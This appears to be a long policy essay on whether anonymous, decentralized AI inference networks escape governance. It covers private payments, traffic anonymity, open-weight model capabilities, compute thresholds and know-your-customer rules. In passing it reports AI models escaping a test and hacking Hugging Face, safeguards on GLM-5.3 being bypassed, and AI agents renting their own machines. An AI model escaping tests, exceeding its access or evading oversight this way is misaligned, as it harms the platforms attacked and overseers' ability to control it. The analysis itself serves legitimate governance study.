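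Their alternative became a working product on October 1, 2026, when the Ethereum Foundation and the Open Anonymity Project launched zkAPI. It works like a prepaid card that can't be matched to its buyer. According to *Ethereum Foundation launches zkAPI to let users pay for AI models* (Abrams, 2026), a user deposits cryptocurrency in a shared vault, which records the balance as a private note. To spend the balance, the user's device produces a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact without revealing the information behind it. The proof shows that one of the funded notes in the vault backs the request, but not which one.

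A server checks the proof and issues a temporary access key with a spending limit. The user sends prompts directly to the AI company with this key, and when the key expires, the server deducts the cost from the private balance. Each payment makes a serial number public, which prevents people from spending the same money twice. Neither the server nor the AI company can identify which depositor is paying.

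The AI company can still read the prompts, unless it also uses sealed hardware. It can refuse requests based on their content or stop accepting a key. But account suspensions are much less effective in such a system, because a banned person could come back with a new key that has no visible connection to the old one.

The deposit is the weak point because it is a public transaction. A reader who commented on *ZK API Usage Credits* observed that it can be traced to a named person through the identity checks at the exchange where that person bought the cryptocurrency. Outsiders can see the deposit before the person has asked anything, but they can't see how the person later uses the money. An investigator would therefore get a list of depositors, which would become less useful as more people joined.

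Patterns of use may reveal more. The former Hugging Face engineer omarespejel pointed out in the same discussion that a server observes the length of each answer, the time before the first token and the speed of generation. These vary with the kind of task, and over many requests they might let the server group those from one user. omarespejel was arguing from experience with such servers and didn't report a test against zkAPI. Grouping requests also wouldn't reveal the user's name unless one of the prompts contained it.

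### The cost of hiding traffic

Even if the payer is hidden and the prompt is encrypted, someone watching the network may see a message leave one house and a message of the same size reach an AI company a moment later. Anonymity networks can make the two harder to link by delaying messages or adding dummy ones. Das, Meiser and colleagues (2017) proved in *Anonymity Trilemma* that, against an observer who sees all the traffic, a network can have at most two of three properties: strong anonymity, low delay and little extra traffic. "Strong" anonymity here means that the observer has only a negligible chance of telling who sent a message.

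A simplified version of the reasoning goes as follows. Suppose a network has N users, and in each short interval one of them sends a real message. Each user also sends an average of β dummy messages per interval, and the network holds a message for at most ℓ intervals. When a message comes out, the sender must be someone who sent something in the last ℓ intervals. For large N, the chance that any particular other user did so is at most about

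ℓ/N + ℓβ

If this number is small, the observer can rule out nearly everyone. To bring it close to 1, the network has to hold messages for about as long as it takes every user to send one, or add enough dummy messages that everyone seems to be sending all the time.

Hiding who is asking is difficult with a chatbot. If 1,000 users each ask 50 questions a day on a network that delays messages by no more than one second, they send fewer than one question per second on average, so an observer usually has only one suspect for each question. For all 1,000 to be equally suspect, each user's device would have to send about one message every second, or more than 86,000 a day, to hide 50 real ones.

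Streaming an answer word by word adds to the burden because the words arrive in a recognizable rhythm. Hiding that rhythm by sending every user 20 one-kilobyte packets each second, day and night, would take about 1.7 gigabytes per user per day. Many home connections could handle that. It would probably be harder to persuade people to leave the software running all the time, which they would need to do because anyone who disconnects drops out of the crowd that hides the users. A service could reduce the traffic by sending each answer in one piece, but users would have to wait for it.

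Batch jobs are much easier to hide. Suppose the same 1,000 people each submit one job a day, such as a pile of documents to summarize. If the network holds every job for a day, any of them could have sent a given job, and the network needs no dummy traffic. If it holds jobs for an hour, only about 42 people could have sent it. That is far from strong anonymity, but may still be too many suspects for an investigator with no other evidence. In either case, an unusually large job would stand out unless the network made all jobs look the same size.

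AI agents fall in between. An agent often needs one answer before it can send the next request, so 200 steps with an hour's delay at each would take more than eight days. Someone who wanted an agent to break into computer systems anonymously would have to accept a very slow attack, leave timing evidence, or run the agent and the model on the same machine.

Das and colleagues note that Tor keeps both delay and extra traffic low, which made it popular but left it open to observers who can match traffic at both ends. Das explains that mix networks get better anonymity by delaying messages, while "dining cryptographers" networks get it by sending much more data. *Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma: User Coordination is not enough* (Das, Meiser and colleagues, 2020) later showed that users who coordinate can do better than the original limit allowed, though its subtitle suggests that coordination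 won't make the problem disappear.

The theorem assumes an observer who can watch the whole network. An AI company or a local police force sees far less, so Tor may be sufficient against them. The trilemma is therefore most useful to intelligence agencies that can collect traffic in many countries, and of little use to a regulator checking ordinary compliance.

### Which secrets hold today

The content of a prompt is what these networks protect best, provided that the user's software encrypts it before it reaches any gateway, checks the attestation, and connects to a machine whose owner will not attack the hardware. Many customers meet none of these conditions. On split-model networks and ordinary rented machines, the operator can often read everything. zkAPI now lets a payer hide well from the AI company, but it had been running for only two months by early December 2026, and its deposits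 leave a public trace. Tor hides a user's address from the company receiving the request, but much less reliably from an agency that can watch both ends of the connection.

The node operator has the weakest protection in TEE networks, because the evidence that reassures customers also helps others identify the machine. Operators on networks without TEEs can stay more anonymous, but customers then have to trust strangers with their prompts. A network where neither operator nor customer can be identified and nobody can read the prompts would need either much faster cryptography or hardware that withstands attacks by its owner.

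The second premise is therefore partly true. In a well-run TEE network, no single party can do all three of identifying the customer, reading the prompts and refusing service, but some parties can still refuse service. The company that runs Darkbloom's coordinator can refuse a request it cannot read, and a gateway can close an account without knowing what the customer asked. These networks can defeat a rule that needs one party with all three abilities, as misuse monitoring usually does. But most of the networks running today still have someone who could comply with a rule that only requires them to stop serving a particular customer or machine.

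## How capable and fast a decentralized network can be

The third premise is that decentralized networks can run models capable of serious harm. This depends on which weights the networks can get and how fast and cheaply their machines can run them. Models with released weights are only months behind the world's best models. Speed depends mostly on whether one operator's machine can hold a whole model.

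### How far open-weight models trail

Developers of closed models don't release the weights. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The group's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months.

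The lag also grows between releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first day a closed model reached a given score to the day the weights of a model with the same score became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

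The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has estimated longer lags. It judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese lab Z.ai released in June, similar overall to a model OpenAI had released six months earlier (CAISI, 2026). In an April evaluation, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models lag by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the shorter estimates may understate the lag.

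General scores can also hide weakness in the skills that matter for serious harm. Hacking is the best measured of these skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates the lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. One test simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from the previous November before it stalled. The simulation had no defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack.

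That summer, the gap was wider on the hardest tasks. The Decoder reports that in a joint British and American test, the leading US models produced a full exploit, a working attack that takes control of a program, in 20 of 41 tasks. GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 produced none.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, was strong at building complete exploits on its own, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had announced the first model that could do this no more than five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has an interest in this conclusion.

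But Epoch AI found much the same in a separate experiment, described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files and steal passwords.

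Even so, Barry calculated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch's hacking index. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports a similar result for the newer Kimi model, which matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest simulated network.

Decentralized networks can already get model weights that people could use to do real damage through hacking. There is less evidence about biological weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with, but this measures the model's safeguards, not how much its answers would help someone make a weapon.

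Capabilities take longer to reach a household computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. Consistent with this, an Alibaba model with 35 billion weights scored 144.9 on Epoch's index in February 2026, against 147.3 for OpenAI's o3 from the previous April, and the margins of error overlap. For small jobs, part of a network's advantage over a home computer is therefore that it can run the largest open-weight models perhaps half a year before an equally good model fits on one card.

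### What stolen weights would change

If someone stole a current closed model and published its weights, the lag would drop to zero. If the stolen model were unreleased, a network could run a more capable model than ordinary customers can buy.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Anthropic used the lag this way when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted organizations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Theft of the model could have ended that head start at any moment. Anthropic could still have banned accounts and watched for misuse on its own service, but neither would have affected the stolen copies.

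A government or criminal group that stole a model might prefer to keep it from rivals rather than offer it on a decentralized network. On a network without sealed hardware, operators can copy any weights they run, so offering the model there would be close to publishing it. Sealed hardware could in principle hide the weights from operators, as it hides prompts, so a thief could sell access without giving the model away. The thief would still need enough memory to hold the model and a network whose managers accepted it.

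### Memory and delay: an illustrative example

Suppose a model has one trillion weights and the network stores each as a 4-bit number (half a byte), which is a common way to compress a model. The weights then take up 500 GB. Holding them takes 21 high-end consumer graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each, or seven of the 80 GB cards used in data centers. Both counts leave out the working memory the model needs for text it has already processed, which grows with the length of the conversation.

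Now put the 21 consumer cards in 21 homes, each running some of the model's layers. Every token has to pass through all the machines in order. If each machine adds 30 milliseconds of internet delay, then:

time per token ≥ 21 × 0.03 seconds = 0.63 seconds

time for 5,000 tokens ≥ 5,000 × 0.63 seconds ≈ 52 minutes

The calculations take additional time. A commercial service that produces 50 tokens per second would finish the same answer in under two minutes. A single server with enough 80 GB cards avoids the problem because the cards sit next to each other, and only the question and the answer cross the internet.

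Some real models are larger than the one in the example. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and SemiAnalysis puts GLM-5.3 in a class of models with 744 billion. The table applies the same assumptions to these two models and to Alibaba's Qwen3, which has 235 billion.

| Model | Memory at 4 bits per weight | 24 GB cards | 80 GB cards | 5,000 tokens across homes, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
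| Qwen3 (235 billion) | 118 GB | 5 | 2 | 13 minutes |
| GLM-5.3 (744 billion) | 372 GB | 16 | 5 | 40 minutes |
| Example (1 trillion) | 500 GB | 21 | 7 | 52 minutes |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 1,400 GB | 59 | 18 | 2 hours 27 minutes |

A chain of home computers can produce far more tokens per second in total than any one user receives, because the first machine can start on one user's token while the second works on another's. With 21 simultaneous requests, the chain produces about 33 tokens per second, but each user still gets only 1.6. Overlapping the work this way doesn't speed up a single answer, because the model needs each token before it can calculate the next.

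Something similar happens inside a single graphics card. To produce a token, the card has to read the model's weights from its memory, and it can use the same read to produce tokens for many customers. Providers therefore run many requests together, which makes each token cheaper but doesn't speed up anyone's answer.

A small, fast model can reduce the delay by guessing the next few tokens, which the large model then checks together in one pass. If each trip through the chain yielded four tokens on average, the 52 minutes would shrink to 13. That is still slow for a conversation, but acceptable for someone who wants a single answer and has no other way to get it.

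Mixture-of-experts models, such as GLM-5.3 and Qwen3, reduce the arithmetic needed for each token but not the memory. Such a model divides many of its weights into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token. Qwen3 uses 22 billion of its 235 billion weights at a time, so it needs less than a tenth of the arithmetic of an ordinary model of its size. All 235 billion weights still have to stay in memory, because the next token may use different experts. This suits machines with a lot of memory and modest processors, but a network of small cards needs as many cards as it would for an ordinary model of the same size.

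### Speeds that engineers have measured

Petals, a 2022 system, ran a model with 176 billion weights on consumer graphics cards at about one token per second, according to its developers. At the time, models did not routinely produce thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering.

A 2026 test was not much faster. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* reports 2.80 to 2.86 tokens per second for a conventional model split across three distant machines on the public internet, even though they had data-center processors. That is about 0.12 seconds per machine per token, four times the delay assumed in the example. At that rate, the chain of 21 homes would take almost three and a half hours to write 5,000 tokens. The comparison is rough because the 0.12 seconds includes computing time and the test used a plain setup without guessing ahead. But it suggests that 30 milliseconds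 is realistic only for machines fairly close together.

BlockTrain's own design avoids the repeated trips by producing a whole passage in one pass through the machines. It reached 335 tokens per second with a 10-billion-weight model and about 4 with a 76-billion-weight model, though the larger test produced a much shorter passage. These tests used random weights, so they measured speed but not the quality of the text. The design requires a model trained for it, so it would not speed up Kimi or GLM.

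Networks that put a whole model on each machine don't have this problem. Phala's own measurements show that its sealed servers lose little speed to encryption, and Darkbloom sends each request to a single Mac. Eigen Labs' *Cost-Efficient Private AI Inference on Verified Macs* advertises models with up to 239 billion weights, and its payment table for Mac owners includes machines with up to 512 GB of memory. That much memory would be enough to hold GLM-5.3 at 4 bits per weight, though Darkbloom's current price list has only two much smaller models.

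A network that needs speed therefore tends to use fewer, larger machines. Almost anyone can contribute a gaming card to a chain, but the chain is slow. Servers with eight data-center cards are expensive, use a lot of power, and usually sit in buildings whose owners know the customer, so the operators of a fast network are easier to find than those of a slow one. High-memory Macs are an exception because they sit on ordinary desks, and they may weaken this pattern as more people buy them.

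### What a decentralized answer costs

Darkbloom charges $0.165 per million output tokens for Google's Gemma 4 26B and says typical providers charge $0.33. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, it charges $0.07, compared with $0.14. According to Eigen Labs, the main cost of running a model on an idle Mac is electricity, because the owner has already paid for the machine.

These prices may not last. Darkbloom takes no cut during the test period and pays Mac owners an extra $10 to $40 a month, depending on memory, for staying online, so customers aren't paying the full cost. Both models are also small enough to run on one 24 GB card at 4 bits per weight, so many customers could run them at home.

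The choice of model affects cost much more than the choice of network does. In AISI's simulated attacks, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at their developers' advertised prices. A network that charged twice DeepSeek's price for V4 Pro would still be far cheaper than Anthropic. Someone planning a serious crime would probably also pay more for privacy, so price is unlikely to stop small-scale misuse.

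### One good answer or a million hours of work

Some harms need only one good answer from a model. If a model could supply the missing step in making a pathogen, it would matter little whether the answer took two minutes or 52. A slow chain of home computers would be enough, and so would one rented server. For such harms, the premise is true as soon as someone releases a model that has the dangerous knowledge. Whether any open-weight model has that knowledge depends on its weights, not on the speed of the network.

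A single hacking operation needs more computing but is still small by industry standards. At the price AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, the $1,000 that each Firefox attack cost would buy about 2.2 billion tokens. Phala alone used to handle 40 to 75 billion tokens a day for OpenRouter's customers, so the operation would have been 3 to 5 percent of one day's traffic. A split network would have difficulty because an agent that had to write one million tokens in sequence would need more than a week on the chain of 21 homes, and by then Mozilla might have delivered the fix.

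Harming many people does not always take much computing either. If a fraudster sent a million people 5,000 tokens of persuasive text each, the 5 billion tokens would cost about $825 at Darkbloom's price for Gemma, plus the cost of processing the victims' replies. The conversations are independent, so the network could spread them over many Macs. The fraudster would probably run out of working phone numbers or bank accounts before running out of computing power.

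The premise is weakest for harms that need agents to do skilled work on a huge scale, such as probing every company in a country for weaknesses or running a large AI research program in secret. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for the simulated attack that would take an expert 20 hours. At that rate, attempting a million hours of expert work would take 5 trillion tokens and cost about $2.3 million with GLM-5.2. Phala used to handle that many tokens through OpenRouter in two to four months, while OpenRouter as a whole handles them in about five hours.

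These figures are rough. Phala's traffic reflected customer demand, and its machines may have been able to handle more. Agents may also eventually need fewer tokens for the same work, or open-weight models may become cheaper to run. But for now, anyone who wanted millions of hours of skilled work from AI agents would have to use most of a decentralized network's capacity, where they would be easy to notice, or use the large data centers that compute governance was designed for.

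## Compute thresholds when capability is bought at inference

The fourth premise is that current rules have no other way to influence what people do with models on anonymous networks. Compute thresholds are the most obvious possible exception, because they impose duties on a model's developer before any network has the weights. Those duties still apply when the user, the prompt and the machine are hidden.

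### What the threshold laws require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training computation passes 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. In the United States, the federal order that set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP was revoked, so the rules come from the states.

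California's SB 53 also sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can check the claims. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill requires safety incidents to be reported within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

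A person who rents out a Mac on Darkbloom has none of these duties. If a criminal runs an open-weight model there, neither the model's developer nor a regulator can see the prompts, so the developer has nothing to report until the damage becomes public. The EU's exemptions for open-source models also assume, as Hu and Rong point out, that officials can identify the provider, and they do not address a developer who uses a pseudonym.

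Some capable models may never reach either line. For a mixture-of-experts model, the training formula counts only the weights that are active for each token. A model with 37 billion active weights and 15 trillion training tokens takes

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The developer would have to use about 45 trillion tokens to cross the EU's threshold.

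SB 53 has already failed to cover a serious incident, even though the company was easy to find and no anonymous network was involved. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said this did not meet the law's reporting threshold. OpenAI had opposed the law but then asked the state to strengthen it, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

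Recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would go further, requiring independent testing during training, development and deployment, and letting the state order an emergency shutdown. A company could shut down a model on its own servers, but not copies that others run from weights it had already published.

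### Getting the same ability from less training

A training threshold works best if the computation used to train a model tracks what the model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. This disclosure weakens the case for assuming that training computation tracks capability.

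Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expects faster gains as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they rely on the 10^26 FLOPs threshold.

The disclosure alarmed some people who want international limits on AI. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called it bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough to train dangerous models. backslashN also says the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training, so Anthropic did not simply leave out a major step.

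Vladimir_Nesov replied that "most" models could still exclude the strongest ones. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If newer methods get three times as much from each operation, an equally good model would still need 10^26 FLOP. These are an outsider's estimates, but the reasoning is sound. A falling compute requirement can remain out of reach of small groups for some time, depending on how fast it falls. The think tank CNAS had earlier forecast that the cost of training a model to a given level would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. Part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware, so the number of operations needed would fall more slowly.

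Developers can also make a model more capable without a large training run of their own. Ansari summarizes four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to do this while staying below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of computation at inference. Another method is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one.

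Extra inference is the route most relevant to anonymous networks, because the user can take it without the developer. One simple method is to let a model try the same task many times. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If tries are independent, a model that succeeds only 2 percent of the time has an 87 percent chance of at least one success in 100 tries. Repeated tries help when the user can easily recognize a success. Someone attacking a program can see whether the attack worked, but someone who wants instructions for making a pathogen has no quick test, and a hundred conflicting answers may be little better than one. Real tries also aren't fully independent, since a model that lacks a necessary fact will fail each time.

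Repeated tries suit a decentralized network, because separate tries can run on separate machines. The steps of one long chain of reasoning cannot.

The trade between training and inference also favors people who ask few questions. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more inference. Suppose the second model has 37 billion active weights and has to write 100 answers of 1,000 tokens to match one answer from the first. The 99 extra answers take about 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP. The smaller training run saves 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so the extra inference would cancel the saving after about 13.5 billion questions. A company with a billion users each asking one question a day would reach that number in about two weeks, but a criminal would ask far too few questions to reach it.

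AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports tests in which letting AI agents use more computation changed how capable they appeared, how difficult a task they could solve, and how fast the frontier seemed to move. The figure a threshold depends on therefore leaves out how much computation users give a model after release.

According to Ansari, Hooker goes further and argues that the relationship between training computation and risk is unstable, and that risk does not always rise with computation. The evidence from Anthropic fits the first claim better than the second, because Kaplan's disclosure mainly concerns improved methods, and more computation still produces a better model when the methods are the same.

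### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds intend a FLOP count to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny, not to settle whether a model is dangerous. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that the developer of such a model notify the regulator. Evaluations and risk assessments follow, and their results inform what safeguards the model needs. The paper also recommends that regulators update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

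On this view, missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious error than requiring some paperwork from the developer of a harmless model above it. Recent efficiency gains make such misses more likely. Since June, Anthropic has proposed that regulators lower the training threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

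A lower threshold covers more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would leave more of the efficient models below it.

A regulator may be able to test a few hundred models. An attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost $85 with Claude Opus, and at that price 1,000 attempts with each of 306 models would cost about $26 million. Finding enough people who can design the tests and interpret the results would probably be harder than paying for the computation. Testers would also have to give a model as much computation as a determined attacker would, or they would underestimate what it can do.

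The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the legal definition of a frontier model, which sets the state's compute threshold. The first recommendation is due by January 1, 2027, and others are due every year after that. In a finding in *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature warned that models behind the frontier may later pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

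AI companies are also discussing a measure called pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt voluntary limits based partly on it. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations misses. But Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. It would also miss any capability a user adds at inference.

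Even if the filter is accurate, the duties it triggers fall on the developer. If an evaluation could delay or prevent the release of weights, it would limit what anonymous networks can run, without anyone having to monitor those networks. The duties described above mostly concern testing, risk management and disclosure, and they give officials little power over someone who runs a model once it is released. The fourth premise is therefore right about use after release, but it overlooks the power these laws give officials over developers. That power may be weak in practice for the models on these networks, since most of those listed for Phala came from Chinese labs, which European and Californian officials would find harder to compel than a local company.

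### What a threshold on inference would catch

A legislature could instead set a threshold on inference. At two operations per active weight per token, a model with 37 billion active weights takes 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP for each token, leaving aside the extra work that long conversations require. It reaches the EU's training figure after

10^25 ÷ (7.4 × 10^10) ≈ 135 trillion tokens

If all of OpenRouter's traffic, 25 trillion tokens a day, went to such a model, it would pass the 135 trillion token mark in five and a half days. Phala's former traffic from OpenRouter would have taken between five and nine years. A person using 10 million tokens a day would need about 37,000 years.

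The table applies the same assumption to uses from earlier in the argument.

| Use | Tokens | FLOP | Fraction of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long answer | 5,000 | 3.7 × 10^14 | 1 in 27 billion |
| A $1,000 hacking job at GLM-5.2's estimated price | 2.2 billion | 1.6 × 10^20 | 1 in 61,000 |
| One year at 10 million tokens a day | 3.65 billion | 2.7 × 10^20 | 1 in 37,000 |
| Attempting a million hours of expert hacking work | 5 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1 in 27 |
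| One day of OpenRouter's traffic | 25 trillion | 1.9 × 10^24 | 1 in 5 |

Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the amount of computation doesn't distinguish a hacker from an ordinary programmer. To catch the hacking job, a legislature would have to set the threshold near 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP. A programmer using 10 million tokens a day for ordinary work would pass that after about seven months, and OpenRouter would pass it in eight seconds. No threshold, however low, could catch a single dangerous answer.

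A threshold around 10^23 FLOP per customer would make more sense. Few individuals would reach it by accident, and it would cover an attempt to hack companies on a huge scale. But somebody would have to add up each customer's use. A decentralized network spreads the work over many machines, so only a coordinator or gateway might know the total. A customer with several unlinked keys would also look like several small customers.

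A threshold could work for large services much as it does for training, by identifying companies big enough to owe the public some care. For a gateway such as OpenRouter, however, the law would have to specify whether the gateway or each provider behind it counts the compute. Ansari notes that even the most detailed technical defense of the EU threshold, by Erben and colleagues, leaves enforcement at inference an open problem.

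### Training without a single data center

Decentralized training would threaten the threshold itself, because regulators need a developer to hold to the law. Kryś and colleagues distinguish it from distributed training, in which one company coordinates a run across several of its data centers. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 that way and remained as easy to identify as before. In decentralized training, members of a community contribute the machines, and no central body coordinates them.

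Both rely on the same technique. Each group of machines trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the groups periodically combine what their copies have learned. Older methods did this so often that the machines needed very fast connections. Newer ones communicate up to 500 times less, so an ordinary internet connection is enough. During the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, machines on different continents synchronized once every 38 minutes. The same methods could make it easier to split a run among several cloud companies so that none sees a total above the threshold.

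Decentralized training has had modest results so far. INTELLECT-2, which has 32 billion weights, came from an existing model that volunteers' machines improved through reinforcement learning. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which it seemed to do worse than the original model, though the decentralized method may not have been the cause. Covenant-72B challenges thresholds more directly because, Hu and Rong report, participants who did not have to trust one another trained its 72 billion weights from scratch over the public internet. It is still much smaller than Kimi K3, which has almost 40 times as many weights.

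A model of Covenant's size takes about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train on each trillion tokens, so it would need 23 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold and 230 trillion to reach California's. The volunteers would have to assemble far more computing power, or train for a very long time, before either law applied.

Organizers of a decentralized training run might find enough machines. Folding@home, a volunteer project for medical research, gathered about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak and passed 10^18 operations per second. At 10^18 operations per second, a perfectly efficient training run would reach 10^25 FLOP in 116 days and 10^26 in a little over three years. If the machines spent two-thirds of their time waiting for data or for each other, the times would triple. These estimates are optimistic. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying Folding@home's raw speed to AI, because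 training is a very different kind of work.

Unreliable machines add to the difficulty. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* tested a method that reduces the memory each worker needs by having it train only one block of a model's layers. On a small text model, the method's error measure was 1.36, close to the roughly 1.32 from ordinary training. But in a simulation of slow connections, quality dropped sharply when fewer than about 60 percent of the workers' updates arrived in time. Waiting longer for updates restored the quality but slowed the run. The company behind the method has not shown that it works for models near the frontier.

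Large AI companies can adopt any improvement that helps volunteers, and they have faster chips and connections. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the companies to stay ahead, and they expect export controls on chips to remain useful. Their paper is from July 2025, but neither INTELLECT-2 nor Covenant-72B contradicts that forecast.

A run that recruits strangers over the internet is also hard to keep secret, because officials could see the announcements that attract participants. They could usually find an organizer too, since no training protocol was fully decentralized when Kryś and colleagues wrote. Stopping the run could become harder, because arresting the organizer might not end it if participants can coordinate directly and replace machines that drop out. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem".

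Volunteers can, however, start from a strong open-weight model instead of training a frontier model from scratch. Kryś and colleagues consider the later stages of training especially well suited to slow connections. Improving an open-weight model at a particular skill can take a tiny fraction of 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold might not cover the work even if one company did it all in one building.

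## Know-your-customer rules when neither side has a name

Know-your-customer rules apply to whoever supplies the computing power, whereas compute thresholds apply to a model's developer. Know-your-customer rules could therefore, in principle, cover the use of a model long after its developer has published the weights. If the rules now in force cover such use on anonymous networks, the fourth premise is false.

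### From banks to cloud companies

An American bank has to collect a name, address, date of birth and identification number from anyone who opens an account, and check that they are genuine. If the customer is a company, the bank usually has to find out who owns it. The bank then watches for transactions that don't fit the customer, reports suspicious ones to the Treasury, and keeps records that investigators can request years later. It can do this because every payment it handles comes with a sender, a recipient and an amount, and it can refuse the payment.

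Egan and Heim wanted companies that rent out AI chips to take on similar duties. In 2023, US cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before providing advanced chips. Under their proposal, these companies would collect identity information, check for fraud, keep records, report customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government, and refuse service to customers the government names. The rules would cover only customers whose total operations exceed a threshold. Banks have long had trouble with customers who split up cash deposits to avoid reports. A customer could split a training run between cloud companies in the same way, so the scheme also needs the companies to cooperate.

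Egan and Heim also wanted providers to confirm that each customer is a legitimate legal entity, so that an AI system could not rent computers for itself. Such a check would exclude customers like the Spore.fun agents, which pay for their own sealed machines.

Heim and colleagues later divided a compute provider's work into four roles. Each requires the provider to see something different.

| Role | Task | What the provider must be able to see |
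|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and infrastructure from theft | Who enters its buildings and systems |
| Record keeper | Keep information that officials may need | Who the customer is and how much computing they use |
| Verifier | Check what customers say about their work | Technical measurements, or the code and data themselves for detailed claims |
| Enforcer | Restrict or end service | Which account or machines to cut off |

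An ordinary cloud company can act as securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. In a network with sealed hardware, the coordinator could keep records and enforce rules, and the machine's owner could be the securer, but neither could verify a detailed claim about the work. The enforcer needs the least information of the four, but someone else has to tell it whom to cut off.

### Customer checks in US law

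In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed the closest equivalent to a bank's duty to identify its customers. The rule would have required American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of foreign customers, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement was based on the 2023 executive order on AI, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule.

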